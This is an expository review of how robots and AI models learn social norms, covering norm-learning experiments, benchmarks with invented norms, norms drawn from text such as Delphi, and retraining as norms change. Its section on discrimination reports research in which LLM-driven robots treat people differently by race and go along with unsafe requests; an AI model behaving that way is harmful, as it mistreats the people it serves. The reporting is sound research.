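Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the interval format on Pepper, a humanoid robot with cameras and a speech system. They drove it to ten places on the Penn State campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper learned to recognise the type of place from video, and was right at four of the five places of a new type and four of the five of a type it had already seen. It learned the norms by asking up to three yes-or-no questions at each place about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk loudly, walk or watch through its camera. An experimenter typed the answers, based on earlier studies of norms.

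Pepper learned that loud talk was acceptable only in kitchens and that it must not watch people in bathrooms. It still had to film a bathroom to recognise it. The intervals were less cautious than those of Sarathy and his co-authors, because a single answer left no uncertainty, producing either [0, 0] or [1, 1]. The experimenter said that quiet talk was not permitted in one library but was permitted in the other, which gave [0, 0.5]. Ayub and Wagner assumed that people would answer correctly, and they left acting on the norms to future work.

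Both systems required people to teach in the form the software expected. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), by Rosen and colleagues, found that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally mixed instructions with ratings. Their choice between the two depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The team therefore represented norms as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is, and wrote one algorithm to estimate that function from both kinds of teaching.

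*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that learns from a teacher how to cross a grid of coloured squares to reach a goal. Some colours stand for rooms it must not enter. The robot estimates a reward for each colour and plans its route from these estimates. If the teacher names the correct move, the software adjusts the rewards to make that move more likely. If the teacher rates a move, the software adjusts the rewards to make it more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the score. Because each reward applies to a colour, the lesson carries over to other squares of the same colour.

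The teachers in this report were also simulations. Instructions tended to prevent violations, and ratings tended to help the robot reach its goal. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% ratings gave the best compromise. Learning went badly when a teacher rated the long-term consequences of the robot's behaviour, because the robot treated each rating as a judgement of its latest move. Depending on how far ahead it planned, it either reached the goal but broke many norms, or obeyed the norms but rarely reached the goal. Rosen and his co-authors later sped up learning by letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable without directing the robot through each one.

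### Arbitrary norms as a test in 2026

By 2026 developers could give a robot a large language model, a program trained on so much text that it has already encountered most common norms. This makes it harder to test whether the robot learns norms from the people around it. If it whispers on its first visit to a library, researchers can't tell whether it learned to do so from the readers or from its training text. So researchers invent arbitrary norms that are unlikely to appear in any text. If a model follows one, it probably learned it from the people or agents around it.

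In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 50 such norms. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten agents go about their business. A hidden norm may require agents to queue in a zigzag, leave by a particular door, move only on certain turns or take seats in a fixed order. Agents are physically able to break the norm, but a red X appears for one step on any that do. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down the norm it has inferred. The researchers then test it in new situations where the shortest path always breaks the norm. To succeed, it must complete the task without any violations.

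| Agent, in a familiar layout | Completed the task without violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller models that anyone can download scored between 0% and 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. The human score shows that the norms can be learned, but it is based on the best human performance on each of 25 norms, so an average person would score lower.

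The models' stated norms improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after another agent was, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalized for one of its own moves. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. A hospital robot that learned as these models do would often have to offend somebody before it learned a norm. When Li and colleagues trained a small model, its success on new norms rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

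NormGym makes sanctions unusually clear by immediately marking every violator. In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer that violates a norm gets only a refusal. The newcomer joins two other agents in a debate over difficult multiple-choice questions and benefits from reading their reasoning. They share it only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include adding a smiley, writing exactly three paragraphs and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal".

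The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B. Given only a record of the last ten debates, it largely failed to follow the norms, and so did Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. The researchers then added a separate component that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the community. The most reliable version copied the style of accepted messages without stating a rule, and it followed the norm about 61% of the time. Another version wrote the rule down before applying it. It reached 63% on Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% on GPT-5 Nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. A third compared accepted messages with refused ones, and a fourth estimated what each agent expected.

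Results also varied between norms that were almost identical. When the norm required messages to begin with an invented word, one component running on Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax". This looks more like a tendency to reproduce certain patterns of text than a general ability to learn norms.

Wynn and colleagues tested models alongside agents with personal habits that nobody enforced. The better a model followed the real norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one case the norm required only a certain symbol, but the model's written rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The team then limited messages to 200 words and gave the agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them left less room for the answer. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback,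 but the models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

NormGym found less of this copying. It gave every background agent an unrelated habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had already mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The eight norms were its easiest, though, and the red marks showed which moves mattered. *Reading the Room* also relied mostly on smaller models, so its results may understate what the strongest ones can do.

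Both tests are easier in some ways than learning norms in a hospital. The norms stay fixed, the other agents enforce them consistently, and the newcomer receives sanctions as clear data, whereas a robot in a hospital would have to notice a frown. Neither test covers whether a norm is worth learning. For example, some of NormGym's norms reserve doors or seats for particular social groups, identified by shirt colour, and an agent earns full marks by keeping to the seats reserved for its own colour.

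## Learning norms from text and pretrained models

A robot that learns only from the people around it may have to offend somebody before it learns a norm. People have already written about many of the norms it will need in children's stories, advice columns, online arguments and etiquette guides. Developers can train software on this text before the robot meets anyone. The robot then starts with norms that nobody had to compile for it, but those norms may come from another country or from several decades ago.

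### A children's comic as a source of norms

*Goofus and Gallant* is an educational comic about two children. Goofus always behaves badly, and Gallant always behaves the way Western society expected a model child to behave when the comic appeared. Researchers can therefore label each action with the character's name, without asking anyone to rate it.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a classifier that Frazier and others had trained on the comic in 2019. It gives a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" two scores. L_norm measures how well the sentence fits normative behaviour, meaning behaviour that society expects, and L_non measures how well it fits the opposite. The classifier correctly labelled up to 90% of the comic's sentences, and 83% and 85% of the sentences in two other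 text collections. The team calls such a model a normative prior because it biases an agent towards expected behaviour without examples of how to behave in the task itself.

The agent in their experiments learned by trial and error which actions brought the most reward. The obvious way to use the prior is to add its score to the reward for the task, but the team considered such a sum hard to tune. The agent can pursue one reward and neglect the other, or settle on a compromise that is neither polite nor effective. One of their alternatives multiplies the two:

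R′ = R × (L_norm − L_non)

R is the reward for the task, and R′ is the reward that the agent learns from.

In one test, the agent plays a text game as a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can get information by asking an informant or by beating him, and the violent route is shorter. Suppose the information earns a reward of 1 either way. The table uses the classifier's average scores for the two actions. The team published these averages on a normalised scale but trained the agent on raw scores, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

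| Action | L_norm | L_non | Task reward (R) | Combined reward (R′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 | 1 | +0.039 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | 1 | −0.024 |

An agent that received only the task reward learned to prefer the shorter, violent routes. With the combined reward, which penalizes beating the informant, the agent learned to take the peaceful routes almost every time.

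The formula worked badly when good behaviour earned no task reward. In another game, the agent stamps forms in a post office and can stop to help customers, but each time it helps, it misses a chance to be rewarded for a form. Helping has a task reward of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any score, so the agent almost never helped. Another version left the reward unchanged and used the classifier's scores to re-rank the available actions at every step. With this version, the agent helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score.

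The agent's behaviour also depended on wording. Online workers had written three descriptions of each action for the classifier to score. With two sets of descriptions, the superhero strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones. A physical robot would need other software to describe what it was about to do, and the classifier might score "takes the patient's arm" differently from "grabs the patient's arm".

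Some of the scores were plainly wrong. The classifier rated "make fun of others" (average 0.324 for normative and 0.202 for non-normative) as more acceptable than "go south" (0.279 and 0.365). Al Nahian and colleagues tested no physical robot and warned against using models like theirs in real settings. They also cautioned that the comic reflects Western norms and that behaviour people once accepted may no longer be acceptable. Designers could replace the classifier with one trained on another society's text, but few collections of text are so conveniently labelled.

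### Rules of thumb from a crowd

A comic covers only a small part of adult life. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected norms for 104,000 everyday situations, each described in one sentence. About 62,000 were titles of Reddit posts from two forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 30,000 came from a collection of short stories about everyday life, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

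Online workers read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The instructions asked them to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. They produced 292,000 rules. Workers then separated each rule into an action and a judgement and answered questions about both. Some of the questions correspond roughly to parts of the formula by Malle and colleagues:

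| Question to the worker | Range of answers | Closest part of a norm |
|---|---|---|
| How does the rule judge the action? | Very bad to very good | Direction of the norm |
| How much cultural pressure do you, or people you know, feel about it? | Strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Deontic force |
| What portion of people probably agree? | Under 1% to over 90% | A guess at what others believe |
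| How legal is it where you live? | Illegal, tolerated or legal | None |

None of the questions covered how many people follow the rule, so the collection doesn't measure prevalence. Agreement is a poor substitute because people often break rules they agree with.

The 137 workers were 89% white, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the rules represent English-speaking cultures in North America, and that other cultures may judge a greeting such as kissing someone on the cheek differently. They also had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to see how much the answers depended on who gave them. Women, people in cities and those in states that vote Democratic tended to guess that more people would agree with a rule, though the differences were small.

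A designer who downloads the collection cannot check this, because the public version leaves out the workers' demographic details. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which used the same 400 rules to study language models, relied on data from the collection's creators for the workers' gender, age and income.

The collection is also likely to contain many disputed norms and relatively few that everybody takes for granted, which are the ones a robot needs first. People ask a forum whether they behaved badly when they are unsure or when somebody has objected. Hardly anyone would ask, for example, whether it was all right to whisper in a library.

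Forbes and colleagues trained several language models to write rules for new situations. The highest relevance score from human judges was 2.78 out of 3. But when the researchers specified how much cultural pressure the action should carry, no model scored above 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching it. The models were much better at finding a relevant topic than at matching the force of a norm. They date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but a robot still needs both abilities.

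### Delphi and its critics

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined Social Chemistry 101 with other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, a training set of 1.7 million judgements. They used it to train Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a judgement. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

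On Norm Bank examples held out of its training, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. "Correct" meant agreeing with the same kinds of workers who had supplied Delphi's training data, and GPT-3 had not been trained on their labels. The result shows that a model can learn a crowd's judgements and extend them to new cases, but not that the crowd was right or that anyone else would agree with it.

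Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to both the data and the purpose. They argued that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's answer was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. A robot that serves drinks should warn a guest about an allergen, but a guest's religion gives it no reason to refuse them coffee.

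They also doubted that the judgements were as diverse as Jiang and her co-authors claimed. All the source collections drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population, and the workers whose backgrounds were known were mostly white and North American. The Delphi team had three workers check each of the model's open-ended answers and used the majority verdict. If 40% of the crowd would reject an answer, a majority of three workers chosen at random would still approve it about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65), and the final label would not show whether anyone objected.

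Another objection, especially important for robots, is that Delphi receives a few words of text without the surrounding scene, and seeing the scene can change how people judge a dilemma. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose differently when they read about a moral dilemma than when they acted it out in virtual reality.

Their central argument is that Delphi prescribes behavior as well as describing what people think. A survey can show that 60% of people disapprove of something, but when a model returns "it's wrong" for a new situation, that answer is an instruction to the user. The two purposes also need different data, because a description should preserve conflicting opinions, while guidance requires choosing between them. They argue that averaging opinions is not a proper way to choose, because communities work out their ethics through debate and dissent,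 and an average only reflects the state of that debate when the data were collected.

In a 2022 revision of the paper, Jiang and colleagues still called Delphi descriptive but acknowledged "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". They placed it within the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles to fit common moral judgements but also reject judgements that conflict with justice. They meant Delphi to supply the common judgements, as a first step towards a system that would do both. The team also argued that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, so leaving them without any moral training is not a neutral choice.

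This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they mistook an average for ethics. It is less convincing on whether Delphi tells people what to do. The revised paper reports that other researchers had used Delphi to steer agents in text games towards social norms, much as Al Nahian's team used the comic. Once a model's judgements determine what an agent does, they work as instructions, whatever its makers call them. A person can ignore a verdict on a screen, but a robot may act on its verdict before the person learns of it.

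### Norms without a norm dataset

Developers can now give a robot norms with a general-purpose language model, and no longer need a collection like the Norm Bank. The model learned by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. To predict well, it has to pick up regularities in how people write about one another. For example, after "The librarian glared at him because he was", the word "shouting" is more likely than "reading". A model trained on many similar sentences will recommend whispering in a library, even though nobody labelled those sentences as norms.

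Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes the model better at following instructions and also adds the norms of the raters and of the company that instructs them. A vision-language model also learns from images paired with text, so a photograph of bookshelves and silent readers can prompt the same recommendation as the word "library".

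A robot's software can send such a model a camera image, a task and a list of possible actions, and get back a plan. It can also use the model to check a plan that other software has made. Some developers instead train the model to output movements directly, and then the robot may follow a norm without producing any text that an engineer could inspect.

The norms in such a model have no clear owner or date. As a simplified picture, imagine that the model calculates the probability of an action a in a context c by averaging over communities g and years t:

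p(a | c) = Σ w(g, t | c) × p(a | c, g, t)

The weight w is the influence that text about a given community and year has on the answer. No real model contains a table of these weights, but the formula shows what happens when one model learns from many sources. Suppose the context is a receptionist greeting a visitor, and all the text concerns one country. The numbers are invented:

| Period the text describes | Weight | Receptionist offers a hand | Contribution |
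|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 0.70 | 90% | 0.630 |
| Spring 2020 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Since then | 0.20 | 60% | 0.120 |
| Average | | | 0.755 |

The model would give a handshake a probability of about 76%, which is not the rate in any of the three periods. If the robot always chose the most likely action, it would offer its hand to every visitor, and would have done so even in the spring of 2020, when almost nobody was shaking hands.

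The weights in a real model depend largely on how much people wrote, not on how many followed the norm. A community that writes little, or whose writing never reaches the internet, will have little influence. The date of a text can also mislead, since a novel from 2015 may describe the manners of 1950. The kind of writing matters too. An etiquette guide describes what people should do, a complaint describes what one person did, and a joke may depend on someone breaking the norm. People rarely write about ordinary compliance, such as a stranger waiting in line.

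A developer can shift which norms the model favors by telling it where the robot is and what year it is. This helps if the training data contained enough text about that place and time. But recent norms are always underrepresented, because people have had less time to write about them and the training data includes nothing written after its cutoff. Developers can train the model further on newer text, though they then have to decide which changes in norms will last.

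Asking a pretrained model where a norm came from doesn't give a reliable answer, because the model produces that answer by the same kind of prediction and has no record of which texts shaped which norm. Even a developer with access to all the training text would find it hard to trace one recommendation to its sources. Nobody can therefore fill in the norm's community slot with any confidence, whereas a designer who uses a survey can at least record whom the researchers asked and when.

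### Discrimination by robots that run on these models

Text also contains stereotypes, and a robot can act on them. In 2022 Hundt and colleagues tested an existing robot-control algorithm and found that it identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races (recounted in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024). The experiment used a few tasks that had little in common with a social robot's work, so it did not show how often a robot would discriminate while greeting or helping people.

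The 2024 paper therefore tested language models on tasks closer to that work, such as deciding how near to stand to a person, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help in a home. It tested for direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or gender, and for whether the models would go along with unsafe requests. Companies and researchers were already showing live audiences robots driven by language models.

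A tester can look for direct discrimination by keeping the task the same and changing only the description of the person. Suppose a model has to choose how far a robot should stand from a visitor. The tester runs the request many times, changes one word about the visitor's ethnicity and repeats the runs. If the average distance goes from 1.0 to 1.4 metres, that word caused the difference. A visitor could not discover this alone, because both distances are acceptable in themselves and each visitor experiences only one.

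Ordinary chatbot tests may miss this kind of discrimination. Developers train models to avoid insulting sentences, but a robot may need only a number from the model, or a choice between two objects. A model that never writes a slur could still make the robot stand farther from some visitors than from others.

Developers have since replaced the 2022 and 2024 models used in both experiments with much stronger ones. The results show what kind of failure to look for, but not how often a robot sold in 2026 would discriminate. A stronger model may have better defences against stereotypes or may have learned subtler ones. A manufacturer would have to test the model, instructions and robot it intends to sell, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

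### Tracing a bad norm to its source

Sometimes a model learns the wrong lesson from sound text. The classifier that labeled mockery acceptable had been trained on a comic in which only Goofus, the badly behaved character, would mock anyone. In other cases, the model reproduces its text accurately, but the robot still behaves badly.

A hospital robot that learned its norms from text might stand farther from patients of one ethnic group than from others for several reasons. The text may have misrepresented how people behaved. If news stories and crime novels often showed people recoiling from members of this group, a model could learn a habit that was much rarer in real life. The text may instead have accurately described an old norm, from a time when the majority expected one another to keep their distance. Or it may accurately describe a current but flawed norm, if people in the hospital's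 city still keep their distance today.

The robot would move the same way in all three cases, so nobody could find the cause by watching it. The hospital could instead measure how far its staff and visitors stand from patients. If they keep the same distance from every patient, the robot's behavior does not reflect a current norm of the hospital. Older surveys or interviews with retired nurses might then show whether the norm ever existed there.

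If the text misreported people's behaviour, developers need more accurate sources, such as records of what people did, because newer novels might contain the same exaggeration as the old ones. If the norm is outdated, newer text should help, provided people have written enough about the change.

If people still follow the norm, more accurate text cannot correct the robot. Somebody has to decide that the robot should not follow it, and then make the model act on that decision. One way to do this is with a robot constitution, a written list of rules in ordinary language that the model must apply when it chooses actions. The hospital would also have to repeat the distance test, because a model whose answers agree with a rule against discrimination can still choose a different distance for some patients.

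## Retraining on recent data, and telling a lasting change from a passing one

A robot whose norms came from old text may follow outdated ones. An obvious remedy is to keep training it on material that reflects current norms, such as new text, new ratings, or records of how people now behave in the place where it works. But a norm ends gradually, as one person breaks it and then others do, so there is no set date on which it stops applying.

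Social scientists use the term norm entrepreneur for a person whose open breach of a norm leads others to abandon or replace it. When Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg began appearing at work in casual clothes, many office workers still expected one another to dress formally. The two men probably helped change that expectation, but at the time an onlooker would have seen only an executive breaking a dress code. Most breaches change nothing, so a robot that follows every breach will adopt norms that never take hold. Ignoring them all would make it late to learn when a norm does change.

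### Choosing how quickly to follow

Suppose the robot at the front desk records how people in the lobby greet one another, leaving out the greetings it starts itself. Every day it calculates x, the share of greetings that were handshakes, and updates a running estimate, e, with a weighted average like the one Sarathy and his co-authors used:

e_t = (1 − a) × e_(t−1) + a × x_t

The designers choose a number *a*, between 0 and 1, that sets how much the latest day counts. The robot offers its hand while *e* is above 0.5.

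If handshakes have long made up 90% of greetings, the estimate e starts at 0.9. If the share then drops to 10% and stays there, the estimate after t days is 0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − a)^t. For a slow robot with a = 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.51 after 13 days and 0.49 after 14, so for two weeks the robot offers its hand to people who mostly no longer shake hands. For a fast robot with a = 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.49 after two days.

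But suppose a stomach bug going round the building lowers the share for only a week. The slow robot's estimate never falls below 0.66, so it keeps offering its hand. The fast robot abandons the norm after two days and needs two days of ordinary greetings to relearn it.

The fast robot also makes mistakes when nothing has changed. If the true share is 60% and the robot sees ten greetings a day, its estimate falls below 50% by chance on about 6% of days. The slow robot's estimate almost never falls that far.

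Designers can weigh these mistakes against each other. A robot that offers its hand during an outbreak may help spread an infection, while one that nods in ordinary times only seems a little distant. A designer might therefore use a = 0.3 while the share is falling and a = 0.05 while it is rising. With the one-week drop, that robot would keep nodding for 12 days after everyone else had gone back to shaking hands.

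The value of a does not determine whether the robot should follow a change. Suppose the staff of two buildings stop shaking hands with visitors from a certain country. In one building, the visitors have asked them to stop. In the other, the staff have been reading hostile news stories about that country. Both robots record the same values of x, calculate the same values of e and stop offering their hands on the same day, whatever value of a the designers chose for both. To respond differently, a robot would need to know the reason for the change or have a fixed moral limit on what it may learn.

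### What people did in the pandemic

A robot sometimes ought to follow a change that will not last, as the COVID-19 pandemic shows. To ignore a year-long drop in handshakes, the robot in the example would need a value of *a* below about 0.002. It would then have offered its hand throughout the emergency, and it would also need more than a year to detect a permanent change.

*Kisses, Handshakes, COVID-19* (Matschke and Rieger, 2020) reports a survey of how people at Trier University greeted others in April 2020, during Germany's first lockdown. Handshakes had been the standard greeting in Germany, but 76.6% of respondents had stopped shaking hands altogether. By September, infections were low and the government had lifted many restrictions, though not its advice on greetings. Only 33.6% of respondents now said they never shook hands.

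This looks like a norm that was returning, but most of the others had not gone back to their old habits. In September, 46.4% shook hands only in exceptional cases, and 2.4% did so as often as before. In national surveys cited by Matschke and Rieger, 90% of respondents said in March that they avoided handshakes, and 89% said so in October. A developer could have concluded that the handshake was returning or that nothing had changed, depending on which question the pollsters had asked.

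The meaning of a handshake had also changed for some people. In September, but not in April, respondents who believed conspiracy theories about the virus were more likely to have kept or resumed the old greetings. Matschke and Rieger suggest that such people may shake hands to show that they think others are exaggerating the danger. A robot that copied them would have seemed to share that opinion.

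In France, the new norm of avoiding touch in greetings weakened and then strengthened again. The median share of people who consistently avoided handshakes, kisses and hugs fell from 91% in the first lockdown to 74% after it, then rose to 82% in the second, according to *Epidemiology of acute gastroenteritis in France from November 2019–August 2021*. In Britain, 62% of respondents to a YouGov poll said they shook hands less than before the pandemic, The Independent reported. YouGov questioned 1,652 people in December 2021, according to ITV's *Britons now less likely to shake hands and hug people* (2021).

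People's own predictions were little help in judging whether the change would last. More than half of the Trier respondents planned to shake hands less often for good. Bruce (2020) reported in *Will Americans go back to shaking hands after coronavirus?* that 47% of Americans expected to shake hands again, 25% did not, and 28% didn't know. In a larger YouGov survey of more than 23,000 US adults, 31% said they would not. Even in March 2023, a journalist was astonished when a doctor in Cologne offered her his hand, according to DW's *German manners* (2023).

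*Changes in Social Behaviour*, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, found that by early 2025 a quarter of people said they were more likely than before the pandemic to try to avoid handshakes, and 9% still tried to keep at least a metre from others. The distancing norm had therefore been temporary for most people. Many had gone back to shaking hands, but a norm based on average behaviour would still be wrong for a sizeable minority.

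Studies that measured personal distance reached conflicting results. *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues, 2024) compared separate groups of 84 to 89 people in Israel, one tested before the outbreak, one in 2020–22 and one in 2022–23. In one task, participants fetched a chair and waited for an interviewer, not knowing that the researchers would measure where they put it. People kept the same distance as before the pandemic, although they now perceived others as farther away than they really were. Most of the 2020–22 group took part in 2022, so the study provides little evidence about the pandemic's first months.

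*Perceived interpersonal distance changes in young Taiwanese pre and post SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which young people in Taiwan moved a figure on a screen towards a stranger until they were about to feel uncomfortable. The average distance was 170 cm in May and June 2022, when infections peaked, and 81 cm a year later. The study had no measurement from before the pandemic. A robot trained on these answers would have about halved its distance within a year, whereas the data from the Israeli participants would have given no reason to change it.

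A robot trained only on material from 2020 and 2021 would probably have learned to stay well away from people and greet them without touching them. Those years produced a great deal of written advice to keep apart, and the robot would have had few examples of ordinary greetings to show that this was an exception.

It would have done better if it had also learned when the norm applied. *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis* (Welsch, Wessels and colleagues, 2021) found that the distance people preferred in Germany varied with the number of infections. The French figures also rose again with the second lockdown. People in both countries seem to have been following a norm closer to "don't touch others while an infection is spreading" than to "never shake hands". A robot that stored the level of infection as part of the context could keep the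 old norm and the emergency norm, and switch between them in the next epidemic.

This would not have helped in early March 2020, when no robot had such a context in its norm base. Infections also explain only part of what happened. Welsch and colleagues found that people expected to keep some of the extra distance even when they no longer risked infection. But *Associations between COVID-19 infection, symptom severity, perceived susceptibility, and long-term adherence* found that the share of people in Los Angeles who said they always kept their distance fell from 50% in May 2021 to 13% in January 2023.

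### Retraining without forgetting

When developers retrain a model, they must decide how far back the data should go. The simplest choice is a fixed window, such as the last two years. If handshakes fell permanently from 90% to 10% of greetings, the average over a two-year window would take a year to reach 50%. A 28-day window would take 14 days, the same as the slow robot. But a short window leaves out anything that happens rarely. With only a month of data, a robot retrained in spring would have no examples of how people greet one another at New Year.

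Developers can instead keep the old examples and give them less weight. The smoothing formula does this by giving an example that is t days old (1 − a)^t times the weight of a new one. With a = 0.05, the weight halves about every two weeks, so last New Year's greetings would again have almost no weight. Developers could use a smaller a for rare occasions, but then they have to guess how quickly the norms for each occasion change.

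Retraining a large model from scratch every time is expensive. In continual learning, developers instead train the existing model further as new examples arrive. Unless they take precautions, this can cause catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so adjusting them to reduce the error on new examples can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

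Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, tested one such precaution on a robot's manners. To build a dataset called MANNERS-DB, they generated 1,000 scenes of a robot in a living room with varying numbers of adults, children and animals. English speakers recruited online rated 16 actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The raters thought it less appropriate for the robot to vacuum or carry large objects close to people, but more appropriate for it to start a conversation when it was near a group and facing them.

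The model stored an average and a variance for each parameter, with the variance representing its uncertainty. Parameters with a small variance changed more slowly during training, which protected what the model had already learned. The typical error on the five-point scale was 0.48 points for a model that learned all 16 actions together, 0.53 for one that learned them in two batches, and 0.63 for one that learned them one at a time. The models had different amounts of data for each task, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference. Once a model had learned an action, its error on that action stayed fairly low while it learned the others.

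Another precaution is replay, or mixing some old examples with the new ones. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, kept only 60 old examples for replay as they trained a model on six indoor settings in turn, starting with a home and ending with a small office. Vacuuming might be acceptable in a living room but not during a meeting, so the model processed the people and their surroundings separately before combining the two.

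| How the model learned the six settings | Typical error on the five-point scale | Rise in error on earlier settings |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, without replay | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| In turn, with replay | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| All together | 0.76 | Does not apply |

The model forgot little even without replay, and replay prevented most of that forgetting. The model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The order of the settings made only a modest difference. All the scenes were computer-generated, and the researchers averaged about three ratings for each image, which hid disagreements between the raters.

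Both studies tested whether a model could learn about new actions or new places. Neither changed a norm the model had already learned, and replay can do harm when that happens. Karpinski and colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of old and new examples. If the reception robot were retrained this way after its community gave up the handshake, and handshakes made up 90% of the old greetings and 10% of the new ones, they would make up 50% of the greetings it learned from. To avoid this, developers would have to delete or relabel the old greetings, but first they would need to know that this norm had changed while others had not.

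The measure of forgetting has a similar problem. It counts any rise in error on old data as a loss, so a robot that rightly dropped an outdated norm would score worse than one that kept it. A fair test would need current ratings for the old scenes.

Developers can't always sort old examples by date. The robot that Ayub and Wagner took around a university campus deleted its images after learning from them. It stored a statistical summary of each type of place and used it to generate artificial examples for later training. This saved memory and avoided keeping pictures of people, but it left no dated images for a developer to check.

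Robots can also pool what they learn. *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (2024) used MANNERS-DB to study a setup in which several robots learn separately and share the results. If one robot noticed a change early, the others could adopt it before seeing it themselves, but they could just as easily adopt a passing habit from a single building.

### Relearning to correct unfair treatment

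Recent data can make a robot less fair if people have begun to treat one another less fairly. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) proposes a framework for robots that move among people. The robot first learns to navigate from human examples and social rules. In a later stage, called relearning, software checks the robot's behavior for bias and trains the robot to correct it.

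The robot keeps a log that can include how close it came to people, how fast it moved and which rules it broke. Software groups similar decisions into clusters and measures how closely each cluster corresponds to a protected characteristic, such as age, gender or race. If the match exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm or subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward. The robot then learns behaviour that avoids the penalty.

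Hurtado and colleagues apply this to an existing navigation model that used a person's gender to set the size of the private zone around them. Its rules never gave women the smaller zone, so a guide robot in a shopping mall would keep farther from them and might lose contact with them on the way. The log would contain a cluster of large distances, mostly involving women. Developers could then remove gender from the model and retrain it.

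Some differences in treatment have a good reason. Hurtado and colleagues accept a robot that changes its speed near older adults, but not one that changes its speed according to race. The clustering software can't make this distinction, so people have to make it when they choose the characteristics and thresholds. The software also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and robots rarely have that information. Hurtado and colleagues suggest that unusual clusters could still prompt someone to investigate. Their case studies of imagined service robots show how the framework could work, but not how much real discrimination it would catch.

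Unlike smoothing, relearning gives the robot a reason to reject a pattern, however common it has become. But it covers only the kinds of unfairness that somebody has listed. If everyone in an office became equally rude to each other, the log would show no difference between groups, and the robot could learn to be rude too.

### Who supplies the recent data

A robot that gives more weight to recent data learns from fewer people. With a = 0.05, a slow robot's running estimate is about as precise as a simple average over 39 days, or roughly 390 greetings at ten a day. With a = 0.3, a fast robot's estimate is about as precise as an average over fewer than six days, or roughly 57 greetings. If 2% of visitors wear a niqab, the slow robot would learn how to greet them from about eight greetings, and the fast robot from about one.

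The people who supply the data may also be unrepresentative. Matschke and Rieger recruited respondents through a university's email system, and in September 74% of them were students and 71% were women. In the CSO survey, 32% of women but 18% of men tried to avoid handshakes, so a developer who surveyed mostly women could overestimate how many people wanted to avoid handshakes.

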